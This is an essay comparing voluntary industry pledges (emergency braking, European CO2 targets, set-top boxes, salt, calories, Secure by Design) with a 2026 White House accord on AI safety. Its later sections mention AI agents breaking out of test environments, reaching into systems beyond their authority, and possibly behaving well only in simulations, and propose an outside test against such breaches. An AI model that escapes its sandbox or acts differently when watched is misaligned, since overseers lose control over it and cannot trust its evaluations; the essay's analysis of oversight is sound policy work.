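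| American pay-TV companies, 2012 | An efficiency standard for at least 90% of new set-top boxes | From 2014 | An independent administrator, with audits and laboratory tests |
| Software companies, 2024 | Progress on seven security goals | One year after signing | Mostly the companies themselves |
| British food companies, 2011 | Salt limits for many kinds of food | End of 2012 | The health department, from company reports |
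| 16 American food companies, 2010 | 1.5 trillion fewer calories sold per year than in 2007 | 2015 | University researchers with sales data |

The American carmakers, pay-TV companies and food manufacturers did what they had promised, but it is much harder to show that they did it because of the pledges.

### Automatic emergency braking

In March 2016, companies with more than 99% of the American car market promised to make automatic emergency braking systems standard. Their sensors, which may be cameras, radar or lasers, scan the road ahead. When a collision is close, the system alerts the driver, and it brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, brokered the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

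Under the terms in IIHS (2016), vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds had to have the brakes by the production year that began on 1 September 2022, and those of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. Each company sent NHTSA a public progress report every year. The table shows the percentage of lighter vehicles that seven of the 20 companies reported making with the brakes in the year to August.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
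|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | Over 95 | Over 95 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |

The share of new vehicles with automatic emergency braking rose from less than a third in 2017 to about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. By August 2020, ten companies were installing it in more than 95% of their vehicles, but five were still installing it in less than half (IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) has the full list). All 20 companies had reached the target by August 2023 (IIHS's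 *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

The promise about heavier vehicles was weaker than it sounded, because the 95% threshold applied to each company's whole production. General Motors already met it in 2023, although only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had automatic braking. Stellantis, the last company to finish, fitted it to all its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

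### Would carmakers have fitted the brakes anyway?

Nearly the whole industry signed, so there is no group of non-signers for comparison. Carmakers also had other reasons to install the technology. NHTSA listed it in its safety ratings, IIHS and Consumer Reports gave better marks to cars that had it, and the European Union was going to require it on new models from July 2022. Mercedes-Benz, which had it on 96% of its vehicles in the first report, would probably have installed it without a pledge.

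Two older safety features offer a rough benchmark. NHTSA reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-visibility technology while the agency promoted them through its ratings. Automatic braking was in about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022, and a year later it was in more than 95% of those built by each company that signed the pledge. If ratings alone would have brought automatic braking to about 70% of vehicles, the pledge may have added 20 to 25 percentage points. But automatic braking may have spread further simply because its sensors became cheaper more quickly than the older features did.

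The slowest companies provide better evidence. General Motors, Porsche and Maserati each rose by about 25 points in the final year, just in time for the deadline. In 2020, Consumer Reports publicly singled out Fiat Chrysler as far behind. Its successor, Stellantis, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022, according to Autobody News' *3 More Automakers Fulfill Pledge to Make Autobrake Nearly Universal*. A company only following the market would have had less reason to hurry before the deadline, though carmakers also tend to add equipment when they redesign a model.

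Some of Jaguar Land Rover's jump from zero may have come from a change in its reporting rather than in its cars. Consumer Reports found that automatic braking was standard on all the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that those systems met the pledge's performance terms.

IIHS first estimated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised this to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. These are forecasts by an organisation that helped arrange the pledge, and the first is based on a guess that a federal rule would have taken three years longer. Even the higher figure is small compared with the nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019 alone, partly because new cars replace old ones slowly.

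### The low standard and the later law

A braking system could pass the pledge's test by slowing a car from 25 to 15 miles per hour before it hit the obstacle, or by taking five miles per hour off the car's speed in each of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour. In *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking Deal a Safety Sellout* (2016), the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". It wanted a test at 40 miles per hour, and complained that companies could sell the brakes as an optional extra at any price until 2022.

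The center and two other groups had petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 for a binding rule. NHTSA refused a year later, in a notice in the Federal Register (2017). The agency argued that the pledge and the safety ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of the rule, and sooner. It added that it could still write a rule later if one proved necessary.

By 2024 NHTSA had changed its mind. It noted that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur in crashes above 25 miles per hour, the highest speed in the pledge's tests. Its new rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, a speed at which a car has about six times the energy it has at 25. Cars must also stop for pedestrians, including in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen more than 24,000 injuries a year.

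Carmakers often fitted better systems than they had promised. NHTSA found that many vehicles from 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid a collision in tests, even at higher speeds than its procedures then prescribed. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported that automatic braking had cut the rear-end crashes it is designed to prevent by about half. The low standard therefore did less harm than its critics feared, although companies were free to do only the minimum.

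The pledge may also have delayed stricter regulation by several years. NHTSA wrote in its 2017 notice that a new standard often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. If it had started then, a rule might have taken full effect between 2023 and 2027. Instead, Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029. Carmakers might have delayed an earlier rule too, as they have tried to do with this one. In January 2025 their trade association asked a federal court to review it, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

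On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Some outlets reported this as final, but it is only a proposed rule, as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* explains. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The carmakers' association considers the 62-mile-per-hour requirement unrealistic and warns of erratic braking, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes safety advocates who call the delay unnecessary and find it odd while the government is speeding up the arrival of self-driving cars, which use similar technology.

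NHTSA's tests suggest that some cars could nearly meet the new standard years ago. But a law has to work for every model, and a system that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 60 miles per hour can cause a crash. Whoever is right about the date, the industry kept a pledge that most of its engineers could already meet and resisted a law that required considerably more.

### Europe's agreement on carbon dioxide

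European carmakers chose a harder target in 1998 and missed it. Through their association, ACEA, they promised that the average new car they sold in 2008 would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) describes the agreement as a way to avoid the threat of European legislation.

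The European Commission published the average every year, so nobody could hide the result. By 2003, with five years left, new cars emitted almost 12% less than in 1995, a little under half the promised cut. In 2008 the average for all new cars in the European Union was about 154 grams, 17% below the starting point.

The members of each association were to reach the target collectively, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. This gave each company a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a carmaker with 5% of sales redesigned its cars to emit 40 grams less. The industry average would fall by only two grams, while that company paid the whole cost and perhaps lost buyers who wanted heavier or faster cars. By contrast, the American braking pledge gave every company its own 95% target, so reporters could name the ones that were behind.

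Some of the reduction also came from customers who switched to diesel. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre, and their share of sales in western Europe roughly doubled between 1995 and 2008, to about half. But they typically emitted more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. The agreement covered only carbon dioxide, so a company could make progress towards its target while making city air worse. Similarly, an AI developer that promised to reduce one kind of harmful answer, and measured nothing else, could make progress on its promise while other kinds became more common.

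In 2007 the Commission reviewed the agreement and found progress towards 140 grams, but concluded that the Union would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures (European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009)). The campaign group Transport & Environment argued that recognition of the carmakers' failure inspired the law that followed (*How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009)).

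That law set a target average of 130 grams, tied each manufacturer's limit to it, and fined manufacturers that exceeded their limits. According to IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the Union phased the law in from 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 to all of them in 2015. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

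Part of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more in 2015. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for instance by using loopholes in how they measured air resistance. A legal limit made companies meet the official target, but a better test would have reduced actual emissions more.

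### Television set-top boxes

Pay-TV companies chose the boxes that decode their signals, but customers paid for the electricity, so the companies had little reason to make the boxes efficient. In 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that these boxes had used 27 billion kilowatt-hours in the United States in 2010. About two-thirds of that went to boxes that nobody was using to watch or record.

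The US Department of Energy was considering a legal energy-efficiency standard for television set-top boxes. In December 2012, 15 cable, satellite and equipment companies, including Comcast and DirecTV, offered a pledge instead. From 2014, at least 90% of the new boxes that the service providers bought would meet version 3.0 of Energy Star, the government's efficiency label. Environmental groups thought this was too weak. A year later, two of them joined a new version of the pledge with tighter limits from 2017, and the department dropped its plan for a standard.

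The companies accepted more outside checking than most AI developers do. An independent administrator collected data on the boxes they bought and published a report every year. Auditors examined company records, and laboratories tested the manufacturers' claims about how much power the boxes used. The companies also published the energy use of each model, so a critic could check a particular box without asking permission.

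The companies passed the 90% mark, and by the end of the 2010s the administrator was reporting that the boxes' total electricity use had fallen by more than a third since 2012. Better design accounts for only part of that drop, because millions of households cancelled pay television in those years. Suppose 100 households each have a box that uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year. If 20 of them cancel and the other 80 get boxes that use 140, total use falls by 44%, but each new box uses only 30% less than the one it replaced. The energy use of an average new box is therefore a better measure of the pledge than the national total.

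Chips were also becoming more efficient, and many companies replaced several large boxes in a home with one recorder and some small receivers. These changes saved the companies money on equipment as well. But they would not necessarily have led a company to put its boxes into sleep mode at night, since it gained nothing from the customer's lower electricity bill. The pledge probably had the most effect where companies had no commercial reason to act.

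The agreement had two advantages that few AI pledges share. Its signers served the great majority of pay-TV customers, so careful companies didn't have to worry much about rivals that hadn't signed. Companies that refused to sign also risked facing a law, until the government dropped its plans for one. The companies later extended the agreement past its original end date in 2017.

### Secure by Design

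The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software companies. By January 2025 more than 250 had signed. They agreed to work towards seven goals and show progress within a year of signing.

| Goal | What a company should show after a year |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password | Steps that measurably increase its use |
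| Default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product | Measurable progress in reducing them |
| Classes of vulnerability, such as errors in handling memory | Steps towards a significant reduction in at least one class |
| Security patches | Steps that measurably increase how many customers install them |
| Disclosure policy | A published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats |
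| Vulnerability records | Accurate and timely public entries on flaws |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better means for customers to detect a break-in, such as activity logs |

Most of the goals concern the product, but those on disclosure and vulnerability records are procedural. Because some of the signers sell the same kinds of software, the pledge had the potential to make secure designs normal across a market.

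But the goals didn't specify how much a company had to improve. A company could raise the use of multi-factor authentication from 40% of its customers to 41% and report a measurable increase. It could also choose which class of vulnerability to reduce and how to count those vulnerabilities. The pledge covered business software, including cloud services, but not physical consumer devices. It was not legally binding, and a company that made no measurable progress only had to be open about what it had tried.

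Several signers published detailed accounts of their work. Amazon Web Services, for example, began to require multi-factor authentication for the most powerful user of each customer account in May 2024, the month it signed, and later reported that hundreds of thousands of these users had turned it on. This is a real change in design, since a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. However, the company had announced the requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, so the pledge can at most have encouraged it to carry the plan further.

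A signer could also make progress and still be vulnerable. Ivanti, which sells software for connecting to company networks, was among the first to sign. In January 2025 it disclosed that hackers were exploiting a buffer overflow in one of its products, an old type of error in which a program writes more data than a piece of memory can hold. CISA had been urging companies to eliminate such errors. This did not prove that Ivanti had broken the pledge, which let it work on a different class of error and gave it a year.

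The pledge has lost much of its support within the government. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the initiative, left CISA in April 2025 during large staff cuts. That June, President Trump cancelled a plan to collect and check statements from federal suppliers about how securely they develop software. Such checks could have given companies a commercial reason to keep similar promises.

By early 2026 the year had ended for every company that had signed by January 2025. There is no known independent count of how many met the goals, and no one has compared signers with similar companies that didn't sign. Such a comparison would be possible because databases of software flaws cover both groups, but it would have to adjust for companies that report more flaws because they search harder for them.

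### Salt in British food

Salt is a good test of a design pledge because the government can measure how much of it people eat. Almost all the salt a person eats leaves the body in urine, so researchers can estimate intake from urine collected over 24 hours, without relying on what food companies say about their recipes.

In 2003, Britain's Food Standards Agency began pressing companies to cut salt. It published voluntary limits for about 80 kinds of food in 2006 and tightened them in 2009. A company that cut salt alone risked losing customers to rivals with saltier food, but if all companies cut salt gradually, people's taste could adjust. The average salt content of bread fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2011. Feng He and colleagues (2014) report that adults' intake fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day over roughly the same period. People may also have added less salt themselves after the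 agency's advertising campaigns.

In 2011 a new government moved the work into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol and other subjects. Those that chose the salt pledge promised to meet the limits the Food Standards Agency had already set for the end of 2012. They reported their own progress to the health department and faced no penalty for failure.

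In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015), Cécile Knai and colleagues examined companies' plans and progress reports. They judged that most companies had probably committed to measures already under way when they joined. Many reports were too vague to show what a company had done. The deal also favoured measures such as customer information over those with better evidence, such as price changes.

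Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) then looked at salt intake in England before and after the deal began. Daily intake had been falling each year by 0.20 grams for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, it fell more slowly, by 0.11 grams a year for men and 0.07 for women. Laverty and colleagues estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 additional cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2017.

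These estimates assume that intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. The fall might have slowed anyway, since companies make the easiest cuts first and salt helps to preserve some foods. The trend after 2011 also rests on little data, because the government had measured salt in people's urine only a few times. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the deal sped up progress. Public Health England, a government agency, found that food companies met only about half of a later set of limits, for 2017. Supermarkets' own brands did much better than other manufacturers' products.

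The limits were voluntary in both periods. In the first, an agency with some independence from the industry set them, monitored the results and could plausibly ask for legislation. In the second, companies helped run the scheme, and the government had made clear that it preferred not to legislate.

### The calorie pledge

In May 2010, sixteen American food companies, including Coca-Cola and Kellogg, pledged to sell one trillion fewer calories a year by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. They could do this by changing recipes, shrinking packets or selling more low-calorie products. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to check the result using sales data.

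Shu Wen Ng, Meghan Slining and Barry Popkin (2014) found that the companies sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54.0 trillion in 2012. The reduction of 6.4 trillion was more than four times the target for 2015. After adjusting for population growth, the reduction was 78 calories per person per day, enough to affect people's weight if they did not eat something else instead.

A company that beats its target fourfold has either made a remarkable effort or chosen an easy target. The target here, a cut of 1.5 trillion calories a year, was about 13 calories per American per day and only 2.5% of the calories the companies sold in 2007. The companies also measured the cut from 2007, so any fall in the three years before they made the pledge counted towards the target.

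A company can sell fewer calories without changing its products. The recession that began in late 2007 changed what families bought, and some customers were switching from sugary drinks to water. If customers bought another company's biscuits, the signers' calorie total fell even though those customers ate no less. Calories sold are therefore a weaker measure of product design than the salt content of bread.

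In a companion study, Ng and Popkin (2014) estimated what would have happened without the pledge. They used records of what households with children had bought since 2000 to project the pre-pledge trend forward, adjusting for economic conditions. Purchases of the signers' products fell after the pledge, but by less than this trend predicted. There is therefore no sign that the companies removed more calories than they would have without the pledge. The result doesn't show that the pledge slowed them down either, because a projection for only two years is uncertain and families' tastes could have changed again.

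## Which features made pledges work, and do AI pledges have them?

Brazil's soy traders made a precise promise that could be checked by satellite, and farmers then cleared far less forest. The food companies that promised to sell fewer calories made an equally precise promise, and researchers checked their sales, but the promise apparently made no difference. The table compares 13 pledges from other industries on seven features that might explain these different results. Britain's salt limits appear twice because a new government changed the scheme in 2011. Many entries are judgements, especially those on cost.

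| Pledge | Precise target | Deadline | Outside verification | Penalty or exclusion | Low cost | Few firms | Credible threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon soy moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2025 | Yes | No | Much less clearing, until traders left |
| British salt limits before 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Salt intake fell |
| Set-top boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept, and probably changed designs |
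| Automatic emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Kept, and probably hurried slow companies |
| 33/50 Program | For the country only | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Calorie pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Target beaten, with no sign that the pledge helped |
| European carbon dioxide agreement | Yes, but shared | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Target missed |
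| Responsible Care | No | No | Not at first | On paper | Partly | No | Partly | No average cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Climate Challenge | Varied by company | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No average effect |
| Sustainable Slopes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Members no better overall |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Partly | Yes | No | Expulsion only | No | No | No | No detectable effect on lending, closed in 2025 |
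| British salt pledge from 2011 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Salt intake fell more slowly |
| Secure by Design | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |

### What the successful pledges had in common

Of the 12 pledges other than Secure by Design, four seem to have changed what companies did: the soy moratorium, the early salt limits, the set-top box agreement and the braking pledge. The evidence is strong only for the soy moratorium, because the other three lack a good comparison group. All four had a precise target, a deadline and a low cost, and outsiders at least partly checked the results.

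The European carmakers' agreement suggests that cost matters a great deal. The agreement had a numerical target, a deadline, yearly checks, few firms and a real threat of legislation. The carmakers still missed the target, because meeting it required expensive redesigns that no single company had to make. But a pledge to take a cheap step may achieve little, because companies might have taken it anyway, as the food companies probably would have. Pledges seem to do the most good when a step is cheap for the company but brings it no profit. Making set-top boxes more efficient is an example, because customers, not the companies, paid for the wasted electricity.

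Only the soy traders imposed a serious penalty, and they imposed it on farmers rather than themselves. Other research gives some support for penalties. In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes run by four trade associations and found that heavy polluters tended to join Responsible Care, while a forestry programme that expelled members attracted cleaner firms.

Twelve cases can't establish any of this firmly. Ten of the 12 had a deadline, so if deadlines made no difference, there would still be a 42% chance that all four successes had one. The same calculation gives about 7% for a precise target, 7% for outside verification and 1% for low cost. These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing seven features makes it more likely that at least one will match the successes by chance. The features also tend to occur together, because companies accept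 a precise target more readily when it is cheap to meet. And it is easy to judge a pledge cheap after companies have kept it.

Two reviews of voluntary environmental programmes support the table's gloomy view of programmes without firm requirements, though both are older than most of the design pledges in the table and neither tests which of the seven features matters most. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2007) concluded that programmes in which governments offer publicity and technical help usually have little measurable effect on participants. They added that useful information may spread to non-participants, a benefit that comparing the two groups would miss. Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese (2009) argued that a programme's total effect depends on how many firms join, how much each improves and whether others copy them. Ten firms that each cut pollution by 20% achieve the same total as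 100 similar firms that each cut it by 2%. A stricter pledge may therefore achieve no more than a weak one if it drives most firms away.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the new term for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day. The one-page text sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full.

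The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, for example, the controls should detect this. If detection takes two hours, the second layer, an internal team, should find out why and get the fault fixed. The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

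These promises are mostly procedural. A company could run all four layers and still release a dangerous model, because the accord sets no limit on how dangerous a released model may be. One clause comes close to a design promise. It calls for companies to keep their models from hacking or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

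The accord's wording is weak, as a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires that committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. By contrast, the accord's signers say they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and they use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is a promise, although it originally had no date.

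The accord also doesn't say who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favourable report. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, likewise notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing.

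### How the accord scores on the other features

The accord does best on cost, because companies of this size can easily afford a team and an auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. This makes the promise easy to keep but limits how much it can change what developers do. Acting on an auditor's findings could cost far more, for example if it delayed a release.

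Six signers are few enough to watch one another, but they aren't the whole industry. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Chinese developers haven't signed either. The carmakers that signed the braking pledge, by comparison, had more than 99% of the American market.

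The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and doesn't provide for expelling a signer. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that it lacks any formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not against one that openly gave up its auditor.

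The threat of a federal law is also weak. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. A June 2026 executive order had already stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance of models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* explains. The accord says only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time. By contrast, when the pay-TV companies made their promise about set-top boxes, the government was preparing a standard it could impose if they refused.

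Even if the White House isn't threatening the accord's signers, other legal developments give them some reason to show that voluntary audits work. Crowell & Moring points to an Illinois law that requires safety audits, new California laws on validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that contains many of the accord's ideas. Baker Botts adds that a White House task force is studying whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable.

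### What outsiders could confirm on each date

On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies and announced dates. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, although The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) described the deadlines as firm.

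| Date | Promise | What an outsider could confirm | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | That the company has announced a team and named its head | Its budget, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it | The contract, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | That the announcement exists, and what it contains | Whether staff follow it |
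| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether its models meet them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance | That the committee met, if the company says so | What the committee learned and decided |

Only the announcement has to be public. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, it should include a roadmap and timetable for controls in critical areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The White House could make the other steps easier to check by publishing the names of each company's auditor, head of team and committee members.

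A company could also meet every deadline without being audited, because it must hire the auditor by 31 December but has no deadline for a first assessment. The auditor will start a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committees may meet when those standards are only days old, so their first review can do little more than check that the right documents exist. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and acknowledged that auditing still needs its own standards.

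Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when the White House announced the dates, so their compliance will be weak evidence of the accord's effect. It would be stronger evidence if another signer gave outside evaluators access for the first time in December and published the terms.

### Turning the clause on hacking into a checkable pledge

The clause that models should not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" gives an auditor no number to test. A developer could turn it into a design pledge along these lines, with figures that are only examples:

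| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Promise | "We will not sell or use any AI agent that enters systems outside its authorised task in one or more of every 1,000 attempts." |
| Measure | 3,000 varied simulated tasks that give the agent a reason to exceed its authority, with no breach allowed |
| Deadline | From 1 July 2027, before anyone uses a new agent for real work |
| Verifier | A named outside evaluator that writes the tasks, keeps them secret, tests the final version and publishes every result within 14 days without needing the company's approval |
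| Consequence | If the company uses an agent that failed or skipped the test, it withdraws the agent within 48 hours. Business customers may cancel and reclaim three months' fees. If the agent was only for internal use, the company pays $100 million into a fund it doesn't control. |

The promise determines how many tasks the test needs. An agent that breaches its limits on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a breach, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the developer could keep repeating the test, that agent would have a better-than-even chance of passing within 14 tries. The evaluator therefore has to publish every attempt, and the developer should have to change the agent before a retest. A good agent that breaches its limits once in 10,000 attempts would also fail about 26% of the time. More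 tasks and a small allowance for breaches would reduce that error.

If the refund were written into customers' contracts, they could enforce it in court. The amount would grow with sales, as does the temptation to release the agent. The company would still control the information about whether it has started using an agent internally, so the evaluator would need access to its computer logs to check.

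An agent might also behave well only in simulations, much as European cars did better in laboratory tests than on the road, so the evaluator should also examine a random sample of its real work. If no developer can yet meet this limit at a reasonable price, the pledge could start with a looser limit and tighten it in stages, as Britain did with salt in food.

### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

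Like the more successful cases, AI has few leading firms, which makes it easier to agree on a standard and notice who breaks it. But coordination among so few firms also raises suspicion of a cartel. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and warn that the accord's joint work on standards may raise similar concerns.

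AI products change much faster than cars. The carmakers had more than six years to fit a known type of brake, and the same test stayed usable. Anthropic released two models between the signing of the accord and its first deadline. A test written in January may be too easy by June, or may miss an ability that no earlier model had. An AI pledge therefore needs a way to update its test, though developers could use the same procedure to weaken the test.

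Much of what a developer does also happens during training, where outsiders can't see it. The soy moratorium worked partly because cleared fields show up in satellite images. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure said that auditors need to know what data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did in use. His company sells storage for such records, but auditors do need them.

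Unlike the soy traders, AI developers can also gain a great deal from a rival's delay, and some of those most likely to gain have not signed any pledge. The soy traders gained little from one another's restraint because they all refused to buy the same soy.

In other industries, people could also learn from a failed pledge and then regulate. Europe replaced the carmakers' agreement with a law about a decade later. The extra pollution in the meantime was harmful, but the law still worked. But if an AI developer releases a model's weights and the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, no later law can retrieve every copy.

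### Is the industrial record too pessimistic or too optimistic?

One argument for more optimism about AI pledges is that the worst pledge failures involved many firms, vague promises and no outside checks, all of which AI developers could avoid. Software is also easier to examine than a factory, because an evaluator can run thousands of tests on an exact copy of the product. Developers can correct some faults within days, while a carmaker may have to wait for a new generation of cars.

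Developers also suffer from some of their own failures. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, which damaged the companies' own plants, but it didn't reduce pollution. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems is more like a plant accident than like pollution, because it frightens the developer's customers and brings investigators. Developers may therefore work hard to keep a pledge to prevent such break-ins.

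The opposing argument is that every successful industrial pledge required something companies already knew how to do. Carmakers could install emergency brakes and food companies could put less salt in bread, but nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable agent that reliably stays within its instructions. AI developers also have more to gain from being first, and soy traders and banks abandoned their pledges when keeping them became expensive. Developers might keep a precise AI pledge for years only because it has never required a major sacrifice, then break it the first time it does.

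The industrial record probably understates how well AI pledges will work when they cover watermarks, filters on training data or limits on what agents may access, provided that outsiders can run the tests. It probably overstates how well pledges to withhold or delay a model will work when rivals are about to match that model, because none of the four successful pledges asked a company to give up its main product while a competitor sold a similar one.
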